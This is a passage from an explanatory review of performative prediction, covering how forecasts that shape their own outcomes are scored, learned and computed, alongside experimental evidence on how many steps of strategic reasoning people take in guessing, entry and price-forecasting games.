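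Suppose a website publishes the chance that a crowdfunding project will reach its target, and a high forecast encourages people to contribute. In this invented example, a forecast of p percent makes the project's actual chance T(p) = 64 + 0.2p percent. The self-consistent forecast is 80%, and its expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the site announces 90% instead, the project's chance rises to 82%, and the expected squared error falls to 0.08² + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.154, the lowest any forecast can achieve. The optimal forecast is therefore 8 percentage points too high.

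For squared error, the size of the mistake follows a simple formula. When the optimal forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error is

p − T(p) = β(p − ½),

where β is the feedback slope at p. The error is therefore never more than half the size of the slope. Positive feedback pushes the forecast away from 50% relative to the truth. If the slope were −0.2 and the self-consistent forecast were still 80%, the optimal forecast would be about 76% and the true chance about 81%. The logarithmic score leads to smaller mistakes. In the original crowdfunding example, it would make the best forecast about 85.5%, for a true chance of 81.1%.

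Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with straight-line reaction functions. For events with two possible outcomes, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, partly because forecasts can't exceed 100%. The researchers then generated 1,000 random reaction functions for forecasts with five possible outcomes, and obtained results for 948 of them. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, was 0.100. Such an error could mean overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount. The optimal forecasts were further from the self-consistent ones, at an average distance of 0.152. These figures depend on how the researchers drew their random functions, so they aren't estimates of a real predictor's errors.

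A different scoring rule can reduce the problem when there are only two outcomes. For any limit on the feedback slope, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the optimal forecast as accurate as the designer wants, by making the penalty for a small error grow exponentially with the forecast. If the slope is 0.2 and the designer wants an error of at most one percentage point, an exponential rule that achieves this penalizes a small mistake nearly nine million times as heavily when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. Training on such a rule would do little to make a model's forecasts accurate when the true probability is low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reaction functions with a given limit on their slope.

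Rewarding accuracy on realised outcomes is therefore different from aiming for accuracy. A developer who wants a self-consistent forecast has to look at both the training penalty and how the training treats the outcome.

### Learning that is right on average

Regret is a standard measure of a learner's performance over many rounds: the learner's total penalty minus that of a rival who faced the same outcomes. Regret is "sublinear" when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

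Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a forecaster has sublinear regret if and only if its prediction errors are also sublinear. For squared error, consider regret against a rival that knows the true probability in each round. When the forecaster announces p, the true probability is T(p), and the rival would announce that instead. The rival's expected penalty would be lower by (p − T(p))², the square of the forecaster's error. Low average regret against this rival therefore means that most forecasts are close to self-consistent. The equivalence doesn't guarantee that any forecaster achieves sublinear regret.

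It matters that the rival is scored on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced. Some researchers instead score the rival on the outcomes that its own forecasts would have produced. Learners with low regret by that measure approach the performatively optimal forecast.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) measure regret against a weaker rival that uses the same model in every round. Many common algorithms, including online gradient descent with a suitable penalty, have sublinear regret against this rival whatever the outcomes. Farina and Perdomo run one of these algorithms for n rounds, producing n models, and then choose one at random for each forecast. Without assuming anything about how people react, they prove that this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do much better on the data that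 the mixture produces. The improvement is at most the regret divided by n, averaged over chance variation in the data.

The proof works because each round's outcome is drawn after the algorithm has chosen its model. The penalties observed during training therefore differ from their expected values only by chance, and these differences cancel out on average, leaving only the regret. The same argument covers several predictors that influence one another's data, such as competing navigation services. When people react to the whole history of models, it gives a similar guarantee about the sequence of models.

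An example from the original work on performative prediction shows what a stable mixture can look like. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above ½, and 1 otherwise, so that no forecast matches the outcome it causes. A predictor that retrains on only the latest outcome forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. If it retrains on all the outcomes so far, its forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching ½, while the outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0. No fixed forecast could do better than ½ on such data, so the mixture of these forecasts is nearly stable, even though almost every one of them misses the outcome by about ½.

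The reaction to a prediction can jump when officials act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where students become eligible for help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Farina and Perdomo say the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. This evidence comes from a predictor in use, but it concerns the students' reaction, not what the predictor learned about it.

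Perdomo's 2025 method, which produces forecasts that are right on average under a chosen collection of tests, also learns over many rounds. One algorithm he uses, K29, keeps a record of past forecasts and their errors. To test a possible new forecast between 0 and 1, it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to cases with similar features and similar forecasts. A total of zero means that forecasts like this one have been neither too high nor too low on balance. The algorithm finds such a value by repeatedly halving the range. If forecasts have been too low even near 1, it announces 1, and if they have been too high even near 0, it announces 0.

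K29 never estimates the reaction function or predicts how people will respond to the next forecast. It corrects for the reaction only by using its past errors, which the reaction affected. A predictor can therefore become accurate on average without reasoning any steps ahead, so average accuracy is not evidence of deep reasoning.

The tests in the K29 guarantees have to vary smoothly with the forecast, so they treat 50% and 50.001% as almost the same. Perdomo gives an example where this matters. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is self-consistent. But a predictor that alternates at random between 50% and a number slightly above 50% is right on average, and no smooth test can detect much of an error. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, which is close to the worst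 possible in this example, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

### When a single stable model is hard to find

The negative results concern a single model that retraining would leave unchanged. They depend on a number that Anagnostides and colleagues write as ρ:

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness / convexity.

Sensitivity limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Smoothness limits how much the slope of the penalty can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Convexity measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards around its lowest point. For a single probability and squared error, smoothness and convexity cancel out, and ρ is the largest absolute value of the feedback slope.

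When ρ is below 1, retraining easily finds a stable model. Retraining slows as ρ approaches 1, but other algorithms avoid much of the delay. Anagnostides and colleagues show that when ρ is just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions always exist but may be very hard to find. Solving one is like searching a building in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit, and all the doors open only one way. You start in a room that has an exit but no entrance. As you keep walking, you can never return to a room you have visited, because that room would need an extra entrance. Since the building is finite, you must eventually reach a room with no exit, which proves that such a room exists. But a short set of rules can describe a building with an astronomical number of rooms, and you may have to walk through most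 of them.

Every problem in PPAD can be translated into a search of this kind. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. They include finding a Nash equilibrium in general games and computing the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Researchers know of no fast method, and most doubt that one exists, although nobody has proved that none does.

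The value of ρ above 1 at which the problem becomes hard depends on the required precision. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even when ρ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147, where ε is the permitted error. If ε is 0.001, for example, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07. Fast algorithms still work in a narrow band above 1, which shrinks as the required precision increases.

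Hard cases exist even when the penalty is squared error and the data respond to the model along a straight line. Solving a set of linear equations is easy, but in the hard cases each parameter must also stay between 0 and 1. At a stable model, a parameter may lie inside this range, or it may sit at either end because the data would otherwise push it past that end. With 100 parameters there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 48 digits. If the predicted outcomes themselves always stayed within the range and followed a straight line throughout, a self-consistent set of forecasts could be found quickly with linear programming, a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities together.

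A second result requires no unproved assumption about computation. It covers algorithms that can learn about the reaction only by proposing a model and seeing what retraining would produce from it. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of times any such algorithm must retrain grows exponentially with the number of parameters, however it chooses the models to try and even if a rough answer is enough. A faster computer would not remove the problem.

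Developers could force ρ below 1 by adding a term that makes the penalty more convex. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that, for probability forecasts, the altered scoring rule is no longer proper, so it would reward false forecasts even when the forecasts had no influence.

The performatively optimal forecast can also be hard to find. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better decision from a model. Earlier work had shown that finding the best model in this setting is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it can be hard to find even a model that no single change of label would improve. Realised-score training is meant to reach the optimum but may stop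 well short of it.

### How the positive and negative results fit together

Perdomo's theorem states that accurate prediction is always efficiently achievable. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, which states that a stable model can be practically impossible to find, because the two theorems are about different problems.

| Result | What the algorithm must find | Reactions covered | Cost |
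|---|---|---|---|
| Anagnostides and colleagues | One model that retraining leaves approximately unchanged | Continuous reactions with ρ slightly above 1 | PPAD-complete, and exponentially many refits in the worst case |
| Farina and Perdomo | A random mixture that no single model beats by much on the mixture's own data | Any reaction | Average shortfall shrinks to zero over many rounds if the penalty is convex |
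| Perdomo | Random forecasts that match outcomes on average under chosen tests | Any reaction in which each outcome is bounded and depends only on that case's features and forecast | Error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases |

The results differ largely because the hardness theorem requires one model that is stable when used every time, while the positive results allow the predictor to randomise its answer. Averaging a random mixture into a single model does not always produce a stable one. In the side-road example, a random mixture of 29 and 30 minutes was right on average. If the service always announced the average of that mixture, about 29.4 minutes, all the drivers would take the side road and the journey would take 40 minutes.

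In their work on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo show that averaging a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a stable model if the reaction is continuous and ρ is at most 1. There is no such guarantee when ρ is above 1, as one would expect if finding a single stable model is hard there. Finding a stable mixture is much easier. Their algorithm does so with a number of deployments that grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters multiplied by the number of digits of precision. Halving the permitted error therefore adds a modest number of deployments, whereas with earlier methods it might have doubled or quadrupled the number needed.

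Perdomo also avoids a difficulty unrelated to randomisation by assuming that each outcome responds only to the forecast for that case, and that forecasts leave people's features unchanged. A lender could then solve for the self-consistent score for each kind of borrower separately, with one unknown each time. In the hard cases of Anagnostides and colleagues, every parameter can affect the data that determine the others. Road traffic is more like these cases, because a forecast for one road changes the traffic on its neighbours.

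### From hardness to limited depth

The theorems give little support to the idea that a predictor must reason to a limited depth because the equilibrium is too hard to compute.

These results concern the worst case. They show that no known fast algorithm works for every reaction function above the threshold, and that any algorithm that relied on refits would fail for some reaction functions. They don't show that borrowers, drivers or investors react in these ways. Real reactions may have a structure that makes the equilibrium easy to find, though nobody has established that they do.

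The hard cases also involve many linked quantities. For a single probability with a continuous reaction function, a self-consistent forecast is easy to find whatever the feedback slope, because a predictor that can calculate T(p) for any p can use bisection. It starts with the whole range and calculates the outcome that would follow from forecasting the midpoint. If the outcome would be higher than the forecast, a self-consistent forecast must lie in the upper half, and if it would be lower, one must lie in the lower half. The predictor keeps that half and repeats.

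In the crop-price example with a slope of −1.5, ordinary steps moved further and further from the self-consistent price of 40. If that price must lie between 0 and 100, a predictor can find it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. A forecast of 50 would lead to a price of 25, so the self-consistent price is below 50. A forecast of 25 would lead to 62.5, so it is above 25. A forecast of 37.5 would lead to 43.75, which leaves the range from 37.5 to 50. After seven calculations the range is less than one unit wide. The predictor has then applied the reaction function seven times, but its answer is very different from the depth-7 forecast, because it tests the midpoint each time rather than the last calculated outcome.

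Finding an equilibrium for two linked quantities is not much harder than for one if the predictor can tolerate a small error. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the two-dimensional problem is hard only for the case where the required precision is exponentially fine. If the two quantities are percentages, a predictor could check all 10,000 or so pairs of whole numbers. This would be enough to find an approximate equilibrium if small changes in the prediction did not change the outcome too much.

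The most serious weakness in the inference is that the theorems apply when ρ is above 1, while limited depth naturally describes a predictor that moves towards the equilibrium and stops early. Such steps reliably approach the equilibrium when ρ is below 1, where the equilibrium is also easy to compute. When ρ is above 1, another step may take the forecast further away, as in the crop example. Computational hardness therefore can't explain why a predictor would stop partway along a path that was leading to the equilibrium. A slope of 0.9 and a tight limit on computing time would explain it better.

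The hardness results are more relevant to a predictor that makes hundreds of linked forecasts, such as journey times across a city or prices across an economy. If people react strongly enough to the forecasts, there may be no practical way to find a self-consistent set, whether the predictor simulates those reactions or its makers retrain it repeatedly. The predictor might instead cycle between several answers, settle on a random mixture, ignore its influence altogether, or reach forecasts that are nearly right for most roads and badly wrong for a few. Reasoning that stops after two or three steps is only one of the possible failures, so researchers would have to test for it directly.

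## How many steps people take in guessing games and entry games

Theory does not settle how many steps a trained predictor will take, but since the 1990s economists have counted the steps people take, mostly in games where each player's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. The evidence in this section comes from people, mainly students playing strangers for small prizes. None of it comes from language models playing games or from predictors in real feedback loops.

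### The beauty contest

John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. The laboratory version, known as the beauty contest, is the guessing game described earlier, in which the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, describe a similar problem in which several developers each choose where to build a resort along the coast of a long, thin country. The country's natural attractions are all at its northern tip. An airport will then open at the average location of the resorts and attractions, and the developer nearest to it will get extra visitors. The attractions pull the average north, so each developer wants to build a little further north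 than the rest. In equilibrium they all build at the tip.

In the guessing game, the best reply to an expected average of p is T(p) = ⅔p, a straight line with a slope of ⅔ and a self-consistent value of zero. From the level-0 average of 50, the steps run

50 → 33.3 → 22.2 → 14.8 → 9.9 → … → 0,

or 50 × (⅔)ᵏ after k steps.

A player can also reach zero by elimination, without assuming that anyone guesses at random. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 can do better than 66.7. If nobody guesses above 66.7, nobody has a reason to guess above 44.4, and so on. These steps produce different numbers from reasoning that starts with random guesses, so people's guesses are some indication of how they reason.

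In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the contest with 166 people in groups of 15 to 18. The multiplier was ½, ⅔ or 4/3, depending on the session, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13. In the first round, guesses averaged 27.1 with a multiplier of ½ and 36.7 with a multiplier of ⅔. Nobody chose zero in either version. Almost half of the guesses were close to one or two steps from 50, and no more than 10% were at three or more steps.

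The sessions with a multiplier of 4/3 suggest that people start from 50 rather than 100. A player who started from 100 would stay there, because higher numbers aren't allowed, but the median guess was 66, which is one step up from 50.

Stopping early did players little harm. In the ⅔ sessions, the best guess in the first round was about 25, so a two-step guess of 22 came close to winning, while the equilibrium guess of zero would have done worse.

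### What repetition changes

Each group played four rounds, and after each one Nagel wrote all the guesses and their average on the blackboard. From the second round onwards, players therefore had a public number to reason from, much as a predictor has its own last forecast. Across the four sessions with a multiplier of ⅔, the average guess fell from 36.7 in the first round to 23.9, 15.9 and 9.2 in the next three.

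The guesses fell mainly because people started from a lower average each round, rather than because they reasoned more deeply with practice. Nagel tested this by counting steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Two steps remained the most common depth, accounting for 31% of guesses in the second round, 46% in the third and 48% in the fourth. Three-step guesses rose from 12% to 25%, but deeper ones never exceeded 8%.

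Each round's average was about two-thirds of the previous one, which is a single step. The typical player's guess was further below the previous average, but a minority of high guesses helped keep the new average up. The winning target was two-thirds of the new average, or about four-ninths of the previous one, which is also where a two-step guess lies. A player could therefore have ended up at two steps just by correcting past mistakes.

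Nagel favours an explanation of this kind. Each guess is measured as a fraction of the previous round's average. A player whose last fraction was too high chooses a lower one next time, and a player whose fraction was too low chooses a higher one. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule, compared with 58% for a rule that everyone always chooses a lower fraction. A player who follows Nagel's rule can look like a two-step reasoner without thinking about anyone else's reasoning. Researchers could likewise mistake a predictor that had learned to correct its past errors for a two-step reasoner.

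With a multiplier of 4/3, the slope is greater than 1, so the guess rises with each step until it reaches the top of the range. Nagel found that 16% of players chose 100 in the second round and 68% in the fourth.

### Populations of mixed depth

The cognitive hierarchy model describes a whole population with a single number, τ, the mean number of steps. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, give the share of players at level k as

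f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

Each level is τ/k times as common as the one below it, so high levels are rare. Camerer and colleagues chose this Poisson distribution because a player at each new level has to repeat all the calculations of the lower levels and then combine them, which puts a growing load on working memory. In their model, a level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups but assumes that nobody else reasons as far. The player therefore believes that the share of opponents at a lower level h is

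f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

The next table compares the guesses in the two standard models when the multiplier is ⅔. The shares assume that τ is 1.5.

| Level | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
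| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The average guess in the cognitive hierarchy model is about 33.5. As players reason more deeply, the guesses in the last column level off at about 22, because a deep reasoner knows that most others stop early. A guess of 22 could therefore reflect almost unlimited depth in this model but only two steps in the other.

Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of beauty contest data. The median estimate was 1.3 and the mean was 1.6, but the groups differed widely. These are some of the results for a multiplier of ⅔:

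| Players | Number | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board members | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper and magazine readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

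*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared laboratory experiments with three guessing-game contests for readers of the *Financial Times*, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Guesses at one, two and three steps were common in every group, but only the readers and the game theorists often chose the equilibrium. Readers chose whether to enter, so the contests probably attracted people who enjoy such puzzles.

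Camerer and colleagues also estimated τ for 60 games of other kinds, mostly small games that they or other researchers had run without feedback. The median was 1.55, and they recommended 1.5 as a general-purpose value. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) challenged this figure in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*. They pooled ten data sets on two-player games and found that τ almost certainly lay between 0.51 and 0.59.

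Any single estimate of how many steps people take is suspect, partly because the cognitive hierarchy model allows no mistakes above level 0. It may have to classify a deep reasoner who makes a careless choice as someone who didn't reason at all. When Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models, the one that predicted best combined limited depth with errors that become rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. They concluded that limited depth and the tendency to avoid larger losses are separate features of human play.

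### Market entry games

In the beauty contest, a player who expects a higher average should guess higher. Market entry games have the opposite feedback. Many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market with limited room, and each wants to enter only if not too many others do.

Camerer and colleagues ran an entry game with 48 students in groups of 12. The market had room for 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of each group's 12 players. Entrants earned $1 each if there was room for everyone who entered, and nothing if there wasn't. Anyone who stayed out earned 50 cents. The players got no feedback between games.

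Suppose there are very many firms and the market has room for 40% of them. Level-0 firms choose at random, so half of them enter. A level-1 firm expects this to overcrowd the market and stays out. In the level-k model, a level-2 firm expects all the others to stay out, so it enters. A level-3 firm expects all the others to enter, so it stays out, and higher levels keep alternating. If the market had room for more than half of the firms, each level above 0 would make the opposite choice. In both cases, a firm's choice never converges as its level rises, just as no single announcement worked for the side road that was either full or empty.

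The cognitive hierarchy model breaks up this alternation, because each firm responds to a mixture of lower levels. Camerer and colleagues estimated a τ of 0.73 for their entry games. With that value and room for 40%, the levels would behave as follows:

| Level | Share of firms | Entry they expect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.2% | none (random choice) | half enter |
| 1 | 35.2% | 50% | stay out |
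| 2 | 12.8% | 28.9% | enter |
| 3 | 3.1% | 38.4% | enter |
| 4 and above | 0.7% | just over 40% | stay out |

Half of the level-0 firms and all of those at levels 2 and 3 enter, or 40.1% of all firms. This is almost exactly the equilibrium share, even though 83% of firms take one step of reasoning or none, because the firms at levels 2 and 3 take the places the others leave open. Camerer and colleagues call the game "pseudo-sequential" because the deeper players act as if they had watched the shallower ones choose first.

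The balance is less exact in very small or very large markets. If there is room for 20% of the firms, everyone above level 0 stays out, but 24% still enter at random. If there is room for 80%, only 76% enter. Real groups make the same errors in laboratory experiments, where entry rises with the room available, but too many players enter small markets and too few enter large ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran some early trials and was surprised by how close total entry came to equilibrium without communication.

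In Camerer and colleagues' own entry games, the equilibrium prediction had a typical error of about 7 percentage points. The cognitive hierarchy model's typical error was about 2 points when they fitted τ to those games, but almost 7 when they estimated τ from other games. The entry data are therefore consistent with a mixture of shallow reasoners, but they don't show that the same mixture explains behaviour in every game.

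A pricing experiment by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran, which Camerer and colleagues reanalyse, compares the two kinds of feedback more directly. Groups of four chose prices from 1 to 30. Players earned more by matching the others' prices in one version, and by pricing high when the others priced low in the other. The equilibrium prices were the same in both versions, at 11 or 14 depending on a player's costs. Median prices were far above equilibrium in the matching version, at 21 and 22.5, and exactly at equilibrium in the other.

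A cognitive hierarchy with a τ of 1.5 reproduces three of these four medians, assuming that players took their payoffs at face value instead of adjusting them for the price level as the rules required. The result suggests that a group of shallow reasoners can be far from equilibrium under positive feedback and close to it under negative feedback. However, the best-fitting τ was 0.6 when players gained by matching the others and 2.6 when they gained by opposing them, so they may also have thought harder in the second version, where misjudging the others lowered their payoffs more.

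### Entry decisions outside the laboratory

In *Who Thinks About the Competition?* (2011), Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao looked for differences in strategic thinking among companies that entered US local telephone markets after a 1996 law opened them to competition. Companies with more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao then estimated a model in which managers differed in their ability to predict what rivals would do. Managers' estimated ability helped predict which companies later succeeded, and it was higher on average after a wave of failures in the industry.

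This fits the idea that some managers think further ahead than others, and that competition drives out those who think less far ahead. But the evidence is indirect because Goldfarb and Xiao inferred the managers' reasoning from which markets their companies entered. Experienced managers might also have chosen less crowded markets because they knew more about local demand.

*Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) cites a second business case, a study in which petrol station managers with higher cognitive skills set higher prices. The study's researchers measured the managers' levels with a separate one-off game and asked them about their pricing. They suggest that level-2 managers foresee that rivals will respond to a price cut, while level-1 managers do not. If so, deeper reasoning changed the managers' behaviour in a market they knew well. However, the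 managers were not paid for their survey answers, which may not describe how they really set prices.

### Ability or beliefs

A player's guess does not show how far that player could have reasoned. Someone who guesses 22 may have been unable to take a third step, or may have worked out that the equilibrium is zero but doubted that the others would. The game theorists in the table averaged 19, though they could almost certainly solve the game. Most of them presumably expected other people to guess well above zero.

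A two-player version of the beauty contest separates the two explanations. With only two guesses, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower one. If the guesses are 30 and 60, the target is 30. Zero therefore can't lose, and a player who sees this doesn't need to predict the other's guess. Camerer and colleagues tried this version on 24 students at Caltech and 24 at Pasadena City College, a nearby community college. The Caltech students averaged 21.7, with zero their most common guess, while the Pasadena students averaged 54.2. Beliefs about the opponent can't justify these guesses, so many of the players must have failed to work out the game.

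Players may also believe that an opponent is rational but be unable to predict what a rational opponent would do. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models leave this out, since every player in them is confident that the others reason less deeply. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2021) tests for this by having participants play two games and then put a value on each. In the smaller game, one of the opponent's choices was best whatever happened, so a participant who believed the opponent was rational could count on a payoff of 12. The larger game was worth more than 12 to anyone who could predict a rational opponent by reasoning in steps, but it could pay nothing if the prediction was wrong.

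Participants who valued the smaller game at least as highly as the larger one revealed that they couldn't predict the opponent. This group included 64% of those who believed the opponent was rational. "My head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum," one of them wrote. About 70% of participants reasoned the same way whether they faced an undergraduate or a PhD student in economics. Many people seem to be limited by the difficulty of the reasoning itself rather than by a low opinion of the opponent.

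Other research shows that how many steps people take varies with circumstances. Alaoui and Penta (2016) model this depth of reasoning as the result of weighing the benefit of another step against the mental effort it takes. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* that this model separates a player's own depth from the player's beliefs about the opponent's depth. Both can change with the stakes and with what the player knows about the opponent.

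Several of Camerer and colleagues' findings fit this account. When they raised the stakes in one beauty contest from $1 to $4 per person in each round, the estimated τ at least doubled, though only 14 people played for the higher amount. Asking players to state what they expected others to do sometimes increased their depth. Average depth also rose with practice, by about 0.7 steps between the first and second halves of a series of 22 games with no feedback. The players had learned nothing about their opponents, so they had probably become better at the reasoning or more willing to do it.

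If depth changes this easily, a person's level in one game may be a poor predictor of their level in another. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite two studies that question whether individual levels are stable across games. Camerer and colleagues' estimates of depth for single games ranged from 0 to almost 16. In a few games their model failed completely, because many players chose the equilibrium even though no number of steps led to it.

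To measure how individuals reason, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had 88 people play 16 different two-person guessing games, in which each rule of reasoning usually led to a different number. Forty-three players matched one rule exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 followed the level-1 rule, 12 followed level 2, 3 followed level 3, and 8 played the equilibrium. Such exact matches are hard to explain as chance or vague intuition. But the other 45 players were harder to classify, and a level-2 player might still have been capable of more steps of reasoning.

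Kneeland (2015) measured depth of reasoning without assuming how level-0 players behave. Four players formed a ring in which each player's payoff depended on the next player's choice. Kneeland then changed one player's payoffs and observed how far around the ring other players' choices changed. A player who thinks only one link ahead has no reason to respond to a change three links away. More than nine in ten participants responded sensibly to their own payoffs, and about seven in ten also allowed for the next player's rationality. Fewer than half reasoned one link further, and about a fifth reasoned two links further. Depth therefore seems to be limited even without the usual assumption about level 0, although participants may have been able to reason further but doubted that the others would.

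Gill and Rosokha measured beliefs directly in an experiment where 394 Purdue University students played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains in the short run by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate. Before each repeated game, the students chose one of ten strategies for the whole game. In the first and last games, they also reported which strategies they expected others to choose.

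Two students might both have chosen always to defect, but for different reasons. One might have thought that others chose their strategies at random, which is a level-1 belief. The other might have expected opponents always to defect, which is a level-2 belief. Their choices alone could not show the difference. Gill and Rosokha classified a substantial fraction of students as level 1 or level 2. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2, and level 2 was more common in the last game than in the first.

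This is good evidence that ability affects depth. But the classification depends on how much error the researchers tolerate. It also has no category above level 2, so it can't show where the students' reasoning would have stopped. A student who moved from level 1 to level 2 with experience may have learned to reason further, or may have noticed that the opponents were not choosing at random.

### The level-0 assumption

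The number of steps counted depends on the starting point. If someone's instinctive guess in the beauty contest is 33, perhaps because it is two-thirds of 50 and comes to mind quickly, then a guess of 22 takes one step instead of the two it would take from 50.

GameNet, a neural network that predicts how people will play simple games, combines a learned model of level-0 behaviour with a series of reasoning steps. It performed best when its designers removed the steps and treated everyone as level 0. This doesn't rule out that people reason in steps, because d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) proved in *ElementaryNet* that GameNet's level-0 part was flexible enough to do strategic reasoning itself. They then built a network whose level-0 part provably can't respond to beliefs about the other player. It predicted people's choices about as well as GameNet when it included reasoning steps, and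 significantly worse without them.

Step-by-step reasoning therefore helps explain human play. However, d'Eon and colleagues also found that predictions got worse when the level-0 part of the model was limited to a player's own payoffs. People who take no strategic steps may still care about fairness or the total payoff, and a researcher who assumes they choose at random may mistake these concerns for strategic reasoning.

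Players also have to learn how deeply others reason. Ebrahimi and colleagues model people who see a biased sample of opponents, for example on a leaderboard that mostly shows players close to their own level. In one version, halving the model's measure of transparency makes people whose average depth is 1.5 respond as if the average were 3. This result comes from mathematics and simulations, but it suggests another reason why the same person might guess differently in two settings.

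### When the opponent is a past forecast

When a predictor's only opponent is its past self, there is no uncertainty about the opponent's move. So the doubts about other people that may explain why a game theorist guesses 19 don't apply, and neither does the uncertainty about level 0. Readers of the forecast may still reason to different depths, but this affects the predictor only through the reaction function.

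Stopping early is also harder to justify for a lone public forecaster than for a player in the beauty contest. A player's guess of 22 can be close to the best one, because other people's guesses determine most of the average. If the outcome were two-thirds of whatever the forecaster announced, announcing 22.2 would lead to an outcome of 14.8, and each further step of reasoning would reduce the error by a third.

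A lone predictor also loses the benefit of a mixed population. In the entry game, total entry was close to equilibrium because firms at different levels held different expectations. If they all believed the same public forecast, every firm would enter when it was below 40% and stay out when it was above. Each further step of reasoning would move the predictor from one of these errors to the other.

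The human estimates of τ can't be used to estimate a machine's depth. Camerer and colleagues attribute the rarity of high levels largely to limits on working memory, and a program that runs a simulation in a loop can add a step without having to remember more. But each step still takes computation, and a learned predictor may never have acquired such a loop. The two-player beauty contest is another reason for caution, because many players missed the best answer even though finding it took only one step of reasoning and no knowledge of their opponent.

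## Human forecasters whose forecasts set the price

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants forecast a price, and a computer then calculates the price from their average forecast. Each participant plays an adviser to a firm, forecasts the price over many rounds, and earns more the closer each forecast is. The price follows the straight-line reaction function described earlier, with a small random shock added:

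price = γ + β × (average forecast) + shock.

These experiments are the closest human counterpart of a predictor in a feedback loop. Participants are paid only for accuracy, and before each forecast they can see all the earlier prices and their own earlier forecasts. Researchers therefore have a good idea of the number each person started from, whereas in a one-off beauty contest they must assume a starting point such as 50.

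The experiments can't show whether people would steer the price to where it is more predictable, because the random shock is the same size at every price and a forecaster would gain nothing by steering. The self-consistent forecast is therefore also the performatively optimal one.

All the evidence in this section comes from people in university laboratories. It doesn't concern trained models.

### Lone forecasters and groups of three

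Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, ran 50-round markets with 176 people in Amsterdam. Fifty-three worked alone, so only their own forecast and the shock determined the price. The others worked in groups of three. The intercept γ was 60 and the feedback slope was −0.5, −0.9, −2 or −4, so the equilibrium price was 40, 31.6, 20 or 12. Participants could always see the price equation on the screen beside the forecast box, and they had no time limit.

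Bao and Duffy compared two theories of how people find an equilibrium. In adaptive learning, people forecast the average of all past prices, which they can do without knowing the equation. In eductive learning, they work out the equilibrium before the first round, by elimination as in the guessing game. If the slope is −0.5, no sensible forecast exceeds 60, so the price can't fall below 30 and therefore can't exceed 45, and so on until only 40 is left. If the slope is −2, this argument fails at the first step, because an average forecast of 60 would push the price to its floor of zero, which rules nothing out.

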